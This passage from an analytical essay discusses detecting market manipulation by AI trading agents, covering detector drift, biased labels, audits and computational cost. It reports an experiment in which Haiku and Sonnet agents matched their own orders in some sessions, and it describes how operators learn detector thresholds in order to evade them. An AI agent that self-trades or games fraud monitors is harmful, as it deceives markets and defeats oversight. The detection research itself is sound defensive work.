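*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models that feedback. In each round, the manipulator looks at which accounts the regulator has frozen, estimates how suspicious an account can look before being frozen, and changes its tactics. Larger changes cost more. This suggests a drawback to closing accounts as soon as they trigger an alert, because the operator may be able to work out which trades caused it. A marketplace could instead wait until payout day and withhold the rewards from every flagged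 account at once. The operator would learn less, but the fake sales would stay on the leaderboard until then.

The defender has to keep adapting too. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that combines risk scores from several sources and adjusts as fraudsters respond to its past decisions. The system also accounts for how many cases human investigators can handle. An agent marketplace could use a similar approach, but it would first need to find out whether its past decisions were right.

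### When honest agents change

A detector can become less accurate even if nobody is trying to evade it, because the activity it monitors can gradually or suddenly stop resembling its training data. Engineers call this drift.

With AI agents, a model update could cause drift overnight. When Nandi and colleagues ran market-making sessions without a gate or a reminder, Haiku matched its own orders in 2 of 120 sessions and Sonnet in 10 of 30. Both models had the same task, but Haiku's sessions covered a wider range of market conditions. If a thousand customers switched from Haiku to Sonnet, self-match alerts could multiply even if the customers' goals stayed the same.

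Small changes in timing can affect the false alarm rate just as much. One honest scripted market maker triggered the spoofing rules in 34 of 40 sessions when it refreshed its quotes every three minutes, but in none when it refreshed them every five minutes. An exchange that measured its false alarm rate on the slower version would have badly underestimated the rate for the faster one.

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) examines drift in detectors that look for Bitcoin fraud in transaction networks. It argues that researchers should train a detector on earlier data and test it separately on each later period, because a good average score can hide a sudden failure. A pattern that identifies fraud may disappear after police shut down a criminal service or a platform changes its policy. The x402 records may contain similar sudden changes, since several of the largest fleets stopped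 within days of a new fee.

Some detectors decay slowly. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes one trained on Ethereum transactions up to the end of 2017 and then tested through 2018 with the same threshold. It caught every known target, and its false alarm rate fell from 5% to about 3%. The next best method caught 84% to 89% of the targets. But each test period also included all the earlier transactions, so the data changed less abruptly from one period to the next. Ethereum users also weren't replacing their trading software with AI agents in 2018, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle that change.

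A marketplace could watch for drift by keeping a set of agents it knows are honest and running them through its detectors after every major model release. This would show whether the false alarm rate had risen, but not whether fakers had found a new way to evade detection.

### Learning from the cases that came to light

Researchers need examples correctly labelled as fake or honest to train a detector or measure its accuracy, but such examples are rare. Wang and Wellman used a simulator because they found too few real order records identified as manipulation. Leaked accounts such as those from Mt. Gox are an exception, but they don't include AI agents. Examples of collusion are even harder to find. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

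Prosecuted cases provide some labels, but they are a biased sample. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) studied closing-price manipulation on four US and Canadian exchanges. They estimated that traders had manipulated about 1% of closing prices, and that roughly 308 to 326 manipulations went undetected or unprosecuted for each one prosecuted. A researcher who trained a detector on the prosecuted cases and labelled everything else honest would therefore mislabel more than 300 manipulations for every one labelled correctly.

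They illustrate the bias with 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators, but the authorities catch nine of those with low IQs and only one with a high IQ. If we looked only at those caught, people with low IQs would seem nine times as likely to manipulate prices, though both groups are equally likely to do so. In the same way, a detector trained on accounts that a marketplace has banned may learn to recognise careless operators, such as those who create 12 accounts in a minute.

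Comerton-Forde and Putniņš correct for this by jointly estimating what makes someone manipulate a price and what makes the authorities catch them. In the example, suppose manipulators are also less averse to risk. Among people with low IQs, nine of the ten who are less risk-averse are known manipulators. Applying the same proportion to the ten less risk-averse people with high IQs gives nine manipulators instead of one. This raises the estimate for the whole group from 10% to 18%, close to the true 20%. The method needs at least one factor that affects only manipulation or only detection, which may be hard to find in a new market.

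A marketplace can take a simpler approach and thoroughly investigate a random sample of accounts. If 1% of accounts were fake, an audit of 1,000 would find about ten. That result would put the true share between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%, and the ten would include some fakes that the usual detector had missed. The audit would be expensive, however, and it can only label an account correctly if the investigators can find out who controls it.

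Without such audits, researchers should be careful about what they call a false alarm. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests its detector against dates from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified rather than clean. An alert on an unverified day could be a mistake or manipulation that nobody prosecuted.

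### More trades and harder cases

Handling more trades requires a different solution from handling trades that are harder to judge. If the marketplace in the base-rate example grew from one million sessions to ten million, it would have ten times as many alerts, but 32% of them would still be right. The marketplace could handle the increase with more computers and reviewers. If honest agents came to resemble fakers and the false alarm rate rose to 15%, a larger share of alerts would be wrong, and faster computers would not fix that.

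The US Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders for shares and options, shows how expensive high volumes can be. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), its designers expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. It received 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The original 2025 budget was $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate, and the 2026 budget is $156 million. So costs rose much less than volume, and efforts to reduce them have had some effect.

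A case can also become harder for reasons unrelated to volume. In January 2026, the SEC approved ending the collection of customers' names and other account details in the audit trail, partly because of privacy concerns. The trail still includes customer identifiers, but regulators have to ask a broker who the customer is.

Simple rules take little computation, even on large records. Dubach checked 6.4 million Polymarket trades for self-matches and quick exchanges between two accounts, and checking twice as many would take roughly twice the computation. Searching for larger groups of accounts could take far more, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible groups of three.

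Network methods avoid most of this work by considering only accounts that traded with each other. The scoring method that Sirolly and colleagues used on Polymarket goes through those pairs once per round and needed only 12 rounds. Tracing shared funding takes more data, because investigators must follow transfers from before the suspicious trades and often outside the market. According to *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, some newer methods that learn how a network changes over time need specialised processors and the network's complete history.

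Language models could check an agent's instructions and logs for evidence that simpler detectors can't use, but running one on every session would be expensive. *PumpSense* (2026), a system that looks for pump-and-dump announcements on the messaging service Telegram, runs a lightweight model first and uses language models only on the roughly 1% of message windows that the first model flags. In a market with one million sessions, the same arrangement would send about 10,000 to the language model, but not the fakes that the first model had missed.
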